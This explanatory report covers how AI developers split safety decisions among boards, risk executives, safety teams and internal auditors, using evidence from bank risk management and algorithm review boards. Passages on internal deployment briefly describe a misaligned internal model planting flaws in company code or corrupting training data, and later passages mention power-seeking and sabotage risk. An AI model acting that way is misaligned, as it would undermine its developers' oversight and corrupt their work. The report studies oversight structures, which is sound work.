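# How AI companies divide safety oversight among the board, risk executives and technical safety teams

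## Who decides on safety inside an AI company

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), still largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train, use and sell. Three groups share that work. The board of directors legally directs the company and answers for its main risks. Senior executives run the company day to day, and one may have a title such as chief risk officer or head of preparedness. Technical safety teams test the models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and build or propose safeguards.

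This three-level scheme follows Martinet, Grey and Cizem in *Governance*, a chapter of the online textbook *AI Safety Atlas*. They look inside companies because the developer sees a new ability first and controls the training runs, the tests and the conditions of release, so it can act sooner than any regulator. They then ask who has the authority to put safety ahead of other goals: whether a safety team can delay a release, whether executives can override the team, and whether the board has the last word. The answers differ from company to company.

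### What each level can do

The board appoints and can remove the chief executive, sets priorities and oversees risk. Because management acts under its authority, the board can also order a halt. But directors usually work part-time, many sit on several boards, and most of what they know about a model comes from the executives they are supposed to oversee. In practice, a board spends more effort checking that a sound process exists than reviewing any single model. In a guide for directors, the nonprofit EqualAI (2026) similarly advises them to make sure that the company has adequate ways to identify, escalate and mitigate AI risks.

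Executives control staff, computing power and time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used all three when he announced a delay in training the company's next model, which ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 November. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of data, moved from November to January. More than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, were to move to safety projects, and the company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A safety team could have recommended these steps, but it probably could not have reassigned that many employees from other departments.

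Technical safety teams test the company's models and are usually the first to know that something is wrong. They understand the findings best, but they can only recommend what to do about them unless the company's rules give them more power.

The textbook's version of the scheme lists "Algorithm Review Boards" and ethics boards under board-level oversight, but an algorithm review board is normally a committee of staff. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews with practitioners who described such committees. Members included privacy officers, clinicians, data scientists and model risk officers, and more than half of the committees relied on volunteers. Such a committee may do excellent work, but it lacks directors' legal duties to the company and authority over its management.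 It cannot dismiss the chief executive, and management can usually dissolve it.

The textbook also blurs a distinction at the technical level, where it groups internal auditors, risk officers and audit committees together. A technical safety team examines the model, while internal auditors examine the company, checking whether the team ran the tests that the policy requires and whether the safeguards work as management claims. The auditors report to the board, and their value depends on having had no part in the work they check. In ordinary corporate usage, an audit committee is a group of directors. Martinet and colleagues do separate safety teams from internal audit a few pages later, when they describe the three lines model, a division of risk work that many banks use.

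### Advice, approval, veto and override

Company documents often state that some committee "reviews" or "oversees" a release. Verbs like these can cover very different powers.

An adviser gives a view that the decision-maker may ignore. An approver has to agree before a launch can go ahead, so the launch is delayed if they stay silent or want another week to read the test results. If someone holds a veto instead, the launch goes ahead unless they object. Approval and veto have much the same effect when there are months to review a project, but not when there are only two weeks, because the reviewer may not have decided by the launch date.

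Whoever can override others without being overridden makes the final decision on safety. If the chief executive can override a safety team's veto, the veto is strong advice. It is strong because the chief executive has to overrule the team openly, perhaps with written reasons, and some executives will find that uncomfortable enough to accept the veto.

Three of the eight review boards that Hadley and colleagues documented had no power to make decisions. The other five decided by majority, unanimity or consensus, or through their co-chairs.

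A right to be informed is also different from a right to decide. A policy that requires an executive to inform the board about a risky release gives the directors no formal say in that release. The information is still valuable to a board, because directors who dislike what they hear can use their general powers to intervene. A staff committee with the same right to be informed can only object. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) can be read in several ways. Under it, the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, and "overseen" by a committee of directors. The word "may" makes consulting the group optional, and "overseen" does not by itself establish whether the directors can reverse a decision.

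### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies usually set out such rules in a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. The company typically names some dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research, and sets a threshold for each. It then specifies when it will test for them and what protections must be in place once a model crosses a threshold. Many companies also name a responsible person, such as Anthropic's "responsible scaling officer".

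According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Martinet and colleagues count twelve published policies by March 2025, most of which then committed the company to pausing development or deployment if a model crossed a threshold before adequate safeguards existed.

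Test results are rarely clear enough for a threshold to work as an automatic rule. Somebody has to decide whether the testers pushed the model hard enough to reveal its full ability, whether the score crosses the threshold, and whether the safeguards are adequate. A framework that defines abilities precisely but is vague about who makes these judgments leaves the real decision open. The company also writes the framework, interprets it and can amend it. Martinet and colleagues point out that voluntary measures of this kind lack enforcement and remain subject to the company's strategic interests, and that insiders often have reasons to keep a concern to themselves.

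### Why internal deployment matters

An AI company may use a new model internally for weeks or months before deciding whether to release it, but much of the public argument about AI safety is about that decision.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too narrow, because a model sold to the public can also do sensitive work inside the company. It instead includes any model that the company uses internally to help with AI research, produce training data, evaluate other models or maintain core infrastructure. This task-based definition is useful for examining who decides on safety, since a company that has already released a model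 still has to decide what the model may work on internally.

Frontier AI companies commonly use new models internally before releasing them. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis since revised, adds that Anthropic appears to have done the same with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI with GPT-5.5. Internal use helps companies develop the next model faster, because the model does part of the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. According to Anthropic, its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from a preview version of Mythos.

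The version of a model used inside the company can also be riskier than the public one. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. An employee may be able to rewrite its instructions. If such a model pursued goals its makers did not intend, or if an intruder gained control of it, it could plant flaws in the company's software or corrupt the training data for later models before any check at public release.

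Trying a model internally first is a sensible precaution against some dangers, especially misuse by strangers, because the company knows its staff, controls the environment, and has a few thousand employees, far fewer people than the general public. It does little against theft or a model that itself misbehaves. It also removes a source of outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper observe that a public release produces complaints from users, studies by outside researchers and press coverage, while internal use produces none of these. If a concern gets lost inside the company, there may be nobody outside who notices the problem.

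A company can withhold a model from release and still use it internally, and this distinction is now under debate. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe fears among staff at both companies. Yeni Şafak's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, says the debate had come to include whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

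One remedy is to review a model's safety before the company uses it internally. Stix and colleagues recommended in 2025 that companies extend their frameworks to internal use, with a dedicated team and an oversight board to supervise it. By its own account, OpenAI now treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, reviews safety before a model advances, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Kwon and Casper's analysis brings out how even an early review can become outdated. Staff can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to new systems, so a model that passed in March may be rather different by June.

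### An invented example

In this made-up example, a company plans to launch a model called Larch in two weeks. Nine hundred employees have used Larch for two months, and it can edit the company's code. The framework requires extra safeguards before release if a model can break into well-defended computer systems without expert help.

On the first day, a tester finds that Larch has broken into six of twenty practice systems. The previous model broke into none. The tester passes the logs and scores to the head of the safety team, who can repeat the test, declare the threshold crossed or file the result as an anomaly. The concern can get lost at this stage even when the team acts reasonably. Odd results often come from a fault in the test, so the team may spend several days looking for one. Or it may report "some evidence of improved cyber ability", which is accurate but too mild to alarm anyone.

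The team confirms the result on day four. Its head sends the executive in charge of risk a two-page memo asking for a four-week delay to build a filter against hacking requests, and for an immediate end to Larch's access to company code. The head has to decide how hard to press and whether to use any formal veto the framework provides. If the memo passes through the manager responsible for the launch, that manager may soften "four weeks" to "ideally some more time". The request to end Larch's access is more likely to be dropped entirely, since everybody is talking about the launch date and Larch has been editing code for two months without obvious trouble.

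The executive reads the memo on day six and weighs it against facts the safety team may not know, such as a contract with a large customer, a rival's expected release, or computing power booked for the launch. The executive can order a full delay, release with some functions switched off, release to a few vetted customers, or rule that six out of twenty does not cross the threshold. An outright refusal would leave a record, but the concern is easier to lose if the executive asks for a second opinion that will arrive on day fifteen, one day after launch. If the executive grants the four weeks but assigns no engineers to the filter, the team will return a month later with the same finding, and the executive will be less patient.

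The board hears of it last, through one sentence in its papers stating that Larch showed an elevated cyber result and mitigations are under way. The directors can ask what "elevated" means, question the head of the safety team without the executive in the room, order a delay or, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive. But their next regular meeting is on day twenty, so unless someone calls a special one, they will learn about the launch after it has happened. Even if the paper arrives on time, the directors may believe they have only been informed, while the executive believes the board has agreed.

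If the directors do read it in time and order a delay, they have to specify what the delay covers, and the order has to be passed back down through the company. If the delay covers only the launch, Larch will keep editing the company's code.

### What to ask of each case

Real cases are more complicated than Larch, but they can be analyzed with the same few questions. Who knew about the danger, and when? Who had the right to decide, rather than only to advise or be informed? Who could be overruled, and by whom? Who controlled the staff, computing power and time needed to respond?

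Charters and frameworks can answer much of the second and third questions but little of the first, which requires evidence from testimony, incident reports or the press. The question about resources is the easiest to forget. A safety team may have a formal veto, but it will have no findings to justify using it if it lacks the computing power to run its tests before the launch date.

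## Banks and hospitals: what studies of risk officers and review boards found

AI companies have had heads of preparedness and safety committees for only a few years, and there are too few of these companies to compare statistically. Banks have a longer record. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that 40% of the large American banks in their sample had a chief risk officer in 1994, and that all of them had one by 2008. Researchers can therefore ask whether banks with powerful risk officers fared better than the others. Health organisations have had such roles for less time, but some now run review boards for algorithms, and some of those boards can stop a project.

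### Effective challenge

Banks use models to estimate things like the chance that a borrower will default. Most are statistical formulas, far simpler than the system behind ChatGPT, but a bank can lose a lot of money if a formula is wrong or if staff use it for something it wasn't designed to do. In April 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), advised banks on both dangers in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

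The regulators said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives to look for faults if they work separately from the people who built the model, and if the bank's pay and culture support them. Competence is the technical knowledge to find the faults. Influence makes the bank act on them, and it comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and the support of senior managers.

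A reviewer needs competence, incentive and influence. In the Larch example, the head of the safety team had the competence and incentive to raise the problem, but not the influence to get a delay. A director has enough influence to stop a launch but may lack the competence to know when to do so.

The regulators also warned banks against relying on a model's users to challenge it. Business managers are less likely to question a result that favours them, and they may decide that a model is safe because its results have been good for the bank. Engineers at an AI company who use a new model to write code know it well, but they could be similarly reluctant to question it because losing access would slow their work.

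The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter dated 17 April, replaced SR 11-7 with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve prepared with the OCC and a third agency. The new guidance keeps effective challenge but lists its conditions as expertise, independence, and organisational standing and influence, and drops the reference to pay. The agencies now hold that the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on how a bank organises its risk function. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before the review is complete, with limits or closer monitoring. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

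The 2026 text excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use them. Applying effective challenge to an AI company therefore means borrowing a principle that bank regulators developed for much simpler models.

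### Whether powerful risk officers reduce risk

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure something close to influence by collecting six facts from company filings about who was responsible for risk at each bank in each year. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board committee in charge of risk: whether at least one independent member had experience in banking or finance, and whether the committee met more often than average across the banks.

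The researchers combined the six facts into a single score, the Risk Management Index. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination capturing the most variation in the data, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

The raw figures show that a title can carry little real standing. Banks had a chief risk officer in 81% of the yearly observations, but that officer was among the five best-paid executives in only 21%. In 69% of the observations, not one independent director on the risk committee had worked in the financial industry.

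The sample was 72 publicly listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks), drawn from the 100 largest by assets at the end of 2007. Together they held 78% of the assets of the US banking system. Tail risk here means the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about twelve days. The researchers compared each bank's score in one year with its tail risk in the next, from 1995 to 2010. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

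Banks with higher scores had lower tail risk. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, which is roughly how much banks typically differ, was associated with a reduction in tail risk of 5.4% relative to the average in the simplest analysis, and 13.2% in an analysis that compared each bank with itself over time. A typical loss of 4.7% on the worst days would shrink to about 4.4% or 4.1%, a worthwhile reduction that leaves most of the risk in place.

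In a separate analysis of the financial crisis, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. The higher-scoring banks seemed at first to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, which could have meant that their risk officers had kept them away from these securities. But the link lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted more fully for bank size.

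Russia's financial crisis of 1998 caused heavy losses at many banks. The banks with high tail risk that year had weaker risk management than the others over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it any faster. Ellul and Yerramilli take this as a sign that a bank's appetite for risk is fairly fixed. If AI companies are similar, a serious incident may not be enough to make them give their risk executives more power.

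### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

A chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive may have to restrain the person who decides their career. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether banks performed differently in the crisis if the risk officer reported directly to the board. They compared how banks were organised in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and their profits over the two crisis years. The full sample contained 372 banks, but reporting lines were available for only about 85, mostly larger ones, because smaller banks tend not to publish this information.

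Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better in the crisis, while banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others in the sample. Aebi and colleagues explain this by a conflict of interest between a chief executive, who may want sales and profits to grow, and a risk officer, who wants to limit the risks taken to achieve that growth. Most of their other measures of risk management had no significant relation to performance, including whether the bank had a dedicated risk committee and whether the risk officer sat on the executive board.

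The same study gives little reason to think boards are naturally cautious. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and did worse in some of the analyses. The researchers suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholder value before the crisis, which meant taking risks that looked profitable at the time. A risk officer who reports to the board might still help, because directors who are independent of management do not necessarily know where the danger is.

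Shareholders may not value a strong risk officer in good years. Aebi and colleagues note that an officer who cut a bank's risks before 2007 could have left it with lower returns than its competitors. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher risk-management scores had better share returns during the crisis, but found no such link in normal years. An AI company that gives its risk executive real power could likewise bear the expense every quarter without seeing the benefit.

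### What the bank studies cannot prove

Banks choose their own risk officers, so a bank's caution may explain both why it takes fewer risks and why it appoints a powerful risk officer. Comparing a bank with itself over time rules out explanations based on constant traits, such as a long-standing conservative culture, but not those based on changes in attitude. After a scare, a bank's leaders might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year, even if the promotion does nothing to reduce risk.

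Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests to separate these explanations. They concluded that changing attitudes could not account for the whole result, but that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart. Aebi and colleagues measured each bank's organisation only once, before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused the reporting line. But some hidden difference between the banks could have caused both the reporting line and the better performance, and the researchers had no valid statistical method for ruling that out.

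Ellul and Yerramilli also considered whether banks appoint risk officers only to satisfy supervisors, while traders and executives keep the real power. If so, the index should have had no relation to later risk, so their results count against this explanation. But the index combines six facts into one number, so a company can't use it to decide which of them to copy. Nor does it show that raising the risk officer's salary makes a bank safer, since high pay more likely reflects standing the officer already has.

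Both studies measured risk officers' formal standing, mainly from public filings. Neither included observations of a risk officer trying to stop a trade, so they cannot show how often officers objected, who listened, or what happened to those who objected repeatedly.

### Review boards for algorithms

Interviews can give a closer view of how decisions are made, but their samples are much smaller. Hadley and colleagues contacted 35 people who worked with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. Eight worked in industry, and three each worked in universities, government and nonprofits. The researchers chose technical staff over managers because they wanted people with practical experience of internal rules.

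Eight of the 17 interviewees described a review board at their organisation, including all four from the health sector, who were anonymous and may not have worked in hospitals. The boards differed a lot in what they reviewed and who made the decision.

| Sector | What the board reviews | Who decides | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects selected by risk | Board has no decision power | Not specified |
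| Technology | Documentation | Board has no decision power | Not yet determined |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals; problems caught before use |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet determined |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs | Tools registered; number and outcomes of reviews |
| Health | Projects on request | Board has no decision power | Not specified |
| Finance | Everything, with depth set by risk | Consensus | Overdue findings |
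| Finance | Everything, with depth set by risk | Consensus | No public failures |

Both finance boards and three of the four health boards could stop a project, but the only technology board could not. One board is far too few to draw conclusions about the technology industry. Six of the 17 interviewees named enforcement as a challenge, and Hadley and colleagues report that it was especially hard where a board lacked the power to stop projects.

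Hospitals and universities already have institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in research, and some writers have proposed using them for AI. None of the interviewees considered the boards sufficient. The boards mainly cover research, many data projects are exempt, and they were never meant to monitor a tool for years after it goes into use.

Four interviewees described an officer who held the decision, and three of those four also had a review board. Giving the decision to one person made it faster and responsibility clearer. The drawbacks included conflicts of interest, too much work for one person, gaps in knowledge and disruption when the officer left. Interviewees described a committee as preferable for these reasons. Their view is compatible with the bank studies, because Ellul and Yerramilli's index scores banks higher for having both a powerful officer and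 an active board committee.

Nearly every interviewee with a review board struggled to say whether it worked. Boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, but no interviewee could name a number that would count as success. The count of approvals is particularly hard to interpret, since a board that approves everything would score well. An absence of public failures is also weak evidence, because a board may have been lucky. Some interviewees worried that staff responsible for AI safeguards are among the first to lose their jobs, because the harms they prevent do not appear in their performance figures.

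Ten interviewees told Hadley and colleagues that integration with existing committees and procedures helps review boards. Finance staff found this easiest, because banks already have a system for managing risk, often the three lines model, and a review board could fit into it. Leadership support, developers' willingness to take part and an existing culture of regulation came next, with six mentions each. Three interviewees considered leadership support the most important factor, since it tends to bring staff, funding and attention.

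Money was the most common obstacle. Thirteen of the 17 people mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said their organisations thought oversight lost money because it slowed development. Two people from finance and healthcare disagreed, saying their organisations put patients or customers first and would not compromise on oversight even when it was expensive.

These are counts of what 17 people mentioned, so they do not measure which arrangements prevent harm. Hadley and colleagues describe review boards as among the more effective approaches, but they base that judgment on the interviewees' experience. They did not compare outcomes at organisations with and without boards, and they caution that their sample is too narrow to generalise from.

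### When the main product is the risk

Banks resemble AI companies more closely than hospitals do. Aebi and colleagues argue that the business of banks is risk, so a bank cannot treat it as a side effect. Bankers can also earn large bonuses from gambles whose losses fall partly on others, because deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue make lenders less careful. An AI company has a similar problem, since it earns the revenue from a release while strangers bear much of the harm if criminals misuse the model. The argument for an independent risk officer with access to the board therefore applies fairly well to AI companies.

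The size of the effect does not carry over to AI companies. Ellul and Yerramilli measured losses to shareholders, and an AI model could seriously harm outsiders without much effect on the developer's share price. A bank's risk officer can also learn from decades of defaults and market crashes. An AI safety team may have to argue for a delay because of a danger that has never caused a loss, which makes it easier for an executive to disagree.

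Rejecting a model is also more expensive for an AI company than for a hospital or a bank. A hospital that rejects an algorithm still treats its patients, and a bank that rejects one credit model can usually go on lending with another. An AI company that holds back its newest model delays a product that much of its income may depend on. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees saw a conflict with profit in organisations that mostly use AI as a tool, and the pressure is probably greater in companies that sell it.

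AI companies also find it harder than banks to meet all the conditions for effective challenge at once. A bank can hire a statistician who understands its credit model well but had no part in building it. Few people understand the most advanced AI models that well, and many of them work for the developers and often hold shares that would gain value from a successful launch. Outsiders have better incentives but usually lack access to the model, the test results and the staff.

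One interviewee from finance said that a low-risk approval could be almost instant, while a complex one took two weeks to a month. Another, from the health sector, said the process for tools used with electronic health records took more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. An AI company could easily replace a model before such a review ended. The company could still give a review board the same power to stop projects as the finance boards have, but the board would need enough staff and computing power to decide within weeks.

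## The three lines model and internal audit as a proposal for AI companies

Banks often organise risk work under the three lines model. The people who run the business take risks and manage them. Risk and compliance staff help them, but also monitor and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check the work of both groups and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) explains how AI companies could adopt the model.

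The model's origins are unclear, but it became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when regulators started to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no public sign that any large technology company or AI lab followed the model by 2023, although the large technology companies seemed to have internal auditors.

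### Who belongs to each line

The first line in Schuett's proposal is the research and product teams. They create the risk, so they are responsible for managing it. They test the model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests and protect it from theft. A research lead is responsible for one project and a middle manager for a broader area. The executive in charge of research or product development has final responsibility, and Schuett advises against splitting it between several executives because that can dilute it.

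The second line consists of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. They supply expertise that researchers may lack, draft policies and run training. They also judge whether the first line is managing risk well, for example by tracking the number of incidents.

Internal audit is the third line. Its auditors interview research leads, sit in on development meetings and look for flaws in the company's frontier safety framework. They can also commission outside tests, and they check whether the three lines arrangement is working.

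| Line | Who belongs to it | Main job | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product teams, led by the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer | Build the models and manage their risks | Chief executive, with risk reports to the board |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance teams, led by the chief risk officer and the chief compliance or legal officer | Support, monitor and challenge the first line | Chief executive; the chief risk officer also reports to the board's risk committee |
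| Third | Internal audit, led by the chief audit executive | Check the work of the other two lines | The board's audit committee |

The chief risk officer and the chief audit executive both report to the board. In a second article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett explains that the risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, while the audit executive tells it how far to trust that assessment. For instance, an auditor might report that the method behind the risk officer's figures is flawed.

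Large technology companies already have risk managers and auditors, but they mostly deal with business risks such as lawsuits. Schuett recommends giving the existing teams responsibility for AI's risks to society, because a separate AI risk team could leave people unsure who is in charge. Smaller labs would have to create an audit team, or at least give one person the job.

### Where the lines and the levels differ

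The three lines differ from the three levels of board, executives and technical teams, though the two are easily confused. The board oversees all three lines. Executives belong to different lines: the chief technology officer leads part of the first, and the chief risk officer leads part of the second. The chief executive manages both. Internal audit does not fit any of the three levels because it is a staff team that reports to the board.

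A technical safety team can belong to either the first or the second line. It belongs to the first if it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, because it is then building part of the product, and to the second if it tests a model that other people built and challenges their plans for it. Schuett's sample organisation chart puts a head of alignment, whose researchers try to make models behave as intended, in the first line. He notes that safety, ethics and policy teams could take on second-line work, but he advises against this because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

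Many safety teams probably do both kinds of work. In the Larch example, the team that found the model's hacking ability also wanted a filter to block hacking requests. If the same team builds the filter and decides whether it is good enough, nobody in the second line has challenged it. The company can avoid this by asking other people to test the filter, even if they work in the same department.

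Lawyers can also belong to either line. They are in the first if they are responsible for the company's legal compliance, and in the second if they only advise. A company that adopts the model therefore has to assign each team to a line based on what the team decides rather than on job titles.

### The failures it should reduce

Schuett argues that the three lines model could close gaps in risk coverage. A gap can arise because nobody is assigned a risk, because two teams each believe the other is managing it, or because the person responsible lacks the time or expertise. At the company that built Larch, the safety team studied Larch's hacking ability and a manager ran the launch, but nobody was clearly responsible for deciding whether Larch should keep editing the company's code. Assigning every risk to a named manager would have exposed this gap before the test results came in.

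It is hard to say how common such gaps are. Schuett cites the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, which includes cases that its editors classed as moderate or severe. He thinks it plausible that gaps in coverage contributed to some of them, but concedes that no public data can confirm this.

Auditors could also find practices that seem sound but fail in use. For example, a company might search for risks using a single list and overlook any that are missing from it. In his article on internal audit, Schuett adds that the people who build a model often also test it. They have strong incentives to release it quickly, so they may play down a worrying result without realising it. An auditor could attend their discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations.

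Frontier safety frameworks create a similar temptation. Many commit the company to pausing if its safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so staff have an incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They might treat the framework as a box-ticking exercise. Schuett recommends that auditors read documents, interview staff and attend meetings to find out whether this is happening. He also mentions an old worry that companies care more about being seen to have an external audit than about what it finds, and accepts that the same might be true of internal audit.

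Finally, the board may be uninformed, because executives may tell directors only what they want to hear. Internal auditors give directors a source of information inside the company that does not answer to those executives. Outside auditors could also inform the board, but they usually see the company only at a single moment, they may lack context, and companies may not want to show them sensitive research. Schuett therefore wants companies to use both internal and outside auditors.

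An independent audit team could also give employees a way to raise concerns. If an engineer thinks a model is showing signs of seeking power and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who objects, the engineer could go to the auditors, who could tell the board. The information would stay inside the company, which matters if publishing it would be dangerous.

### How much a separate source of information is worth

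As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and the safety team, the risk executive and the board each have a 20% chance of missing it. If all three examine the model independently, and any one of them can stop the release, the chance that they all miss the flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

But executives and directors rarely examine a model themselves and instead read the safety team's report. If the team has missed the flaw, it will not be in the report, and the executive and the board will miss it too. The probability that all three miss it is then 0.2, the same as if the team had worked alone, so a company that believes it has three layers of protection may have only one.

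An internal auditor who looks at the evidence directly, can report to the board separately and catches half of what the team missed would lower the probability to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If managers persuaded the auditor to drop half of those findings, it would rise to 0.15. If the auditor only read the team's report, it would return to 0.2.

The calculation assumes that the board acts on everything the auditor tells it, and it covers only flaws that the safety team misses. If the team finds a flaw but describes it too mildly, an experienced executive or director might still notice and ask for the test logs. But having another committee read the same report would not help catch flaws that the report leaves out.

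### The model's record in other industries

Critics of the three lines model have found similar problems in banking. Arndorfer and Minto, whose 2015 paper Schuett summarises, observed that business staff often had more to gain from profits than from reducing risks. They also observed that risk staff worked too closely with business staff and often lacked the skills to challenge them. The quality of internal audit, they noted, depended on individual auditors, whose knowledge could be inadequate.

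Other critics worry that the model blurs responsibility, since each line may assume that another will catch a problem. Davies and Zhivitskaya wrote in a 2018 article, which Schuett cites, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Risk staff may also fail to realise that they see only what the business staff choose to show them. An AI company could easily have the same problem, because the researchers who build a model decide which tests to run and how to describe the results.

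Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line. The idea has been much less popular than the original three lines model, partly because more lines would complicate the arrangement. Schuett thinks the criticisms deserve attention but do not discredit the model as a whole.

There is little evidence that the three lines model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the full model reduces risk, and the bank studies of chief risk officers tested only one part of it. There is some evidence for internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units thought risk had fallen more than managers of units without an audit did, but they may have been wrong, and the sample was small. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked first- and second-line practices to better financial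 performance, which is different from preventing harm to the public.

Schuett acknowledges that his case for the model is mostly theoretical. He also argues that the model's success depends largely on how a company implements it, and that past scandals might reflect poor implementation. This is reasonable, but it makes the proposal hard to test, because supporters can always blame a failure on poor implementation.

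### What internal auditors would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical choices a company faces in setting up internal audit. The company first has to decide what its auditors should examine, and the paper compares audits of models, systems and governance.

Auditing a model means checking whether its safety tests reflect how it really behaves, and whether its filters still block harmful answers when an attacker tries to get around them. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. The findings also soon become outdated because attackers keep inventing new methods, and filters offer no protection if someone steals the model.

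A system audit covers the controls around the model. Auditors might check who can use an unreleased version, whether the logs record what those people do with it, and whether the company could contain an incident. Experienced IT auditors already have many of the skills needed. They can tell whether the company would notice someone misusing the model, but not how much damage the model could do.

Governance audits examine who makes decisions, what information they have and whether anyone can overrule them. They are the cheapest kind of audit, and their findings stay accurate longest because companies seldom change their decision rights. At Larch's developer, such an audit might have revealed in advance that there was no reliable way to get an urgent finding to directors between regular meetings.

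However, sound governance on paper can hide technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. It had documented its risks and procedures for handling incidents, but had not patched known weaknesses in its software, which attackers exploited. The researchers therefore see value in combining all three kinds of audit, though this costs the most.

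Under the proposal, the chief audit executive ranks the company's risks, drafts an audit plan focused on the largest, and asks the board to approve it. The sample plan allots 100 days to an audit of tests for hacking ability, 100 to safety filters and 80 to incident response. If these are days of one auditor's time, the three audits would take more than a full working year.

### Who should do the audits, and how often

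Few people know both AI and internal auditing. Schuett suggests that companies hire some professional auditors and train them in AI, and some AI governance experts and train them in auditing. An AI company could also recruit from its own safety team, but those recruits might then audit controls they had recently designed. Gomez and colleagues note that a waiting period before recruits audit their former work would reduce this problem.

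The company can instead hire an outside firm to do all its internal audit work. This is quick to set up and looks more independent, but the firm may not understand the company's technology, and the company would have to share sensitive information with it. The firm may also want to sell the company other services, which gives it a reason to avoid upsetting management. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, later shared the work between its own staff and outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

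Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in specialists for particular audits. The most secret material can then stay with internal staff. Anthropic has tried something similar outside a formal audit function. It reviewed its report on sabotage risk (the danger that a model might undermine the company's work) internally and also had METR, an outside evaluation organisation, review it. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself.

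Managers can more easily influence auditors whom the company employs directly. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors even when they formally report to the board, so he also recommends outside reviews. A board could also appoint the audit executive and set their pay, since the reporting line alone may not keep auditors independent.

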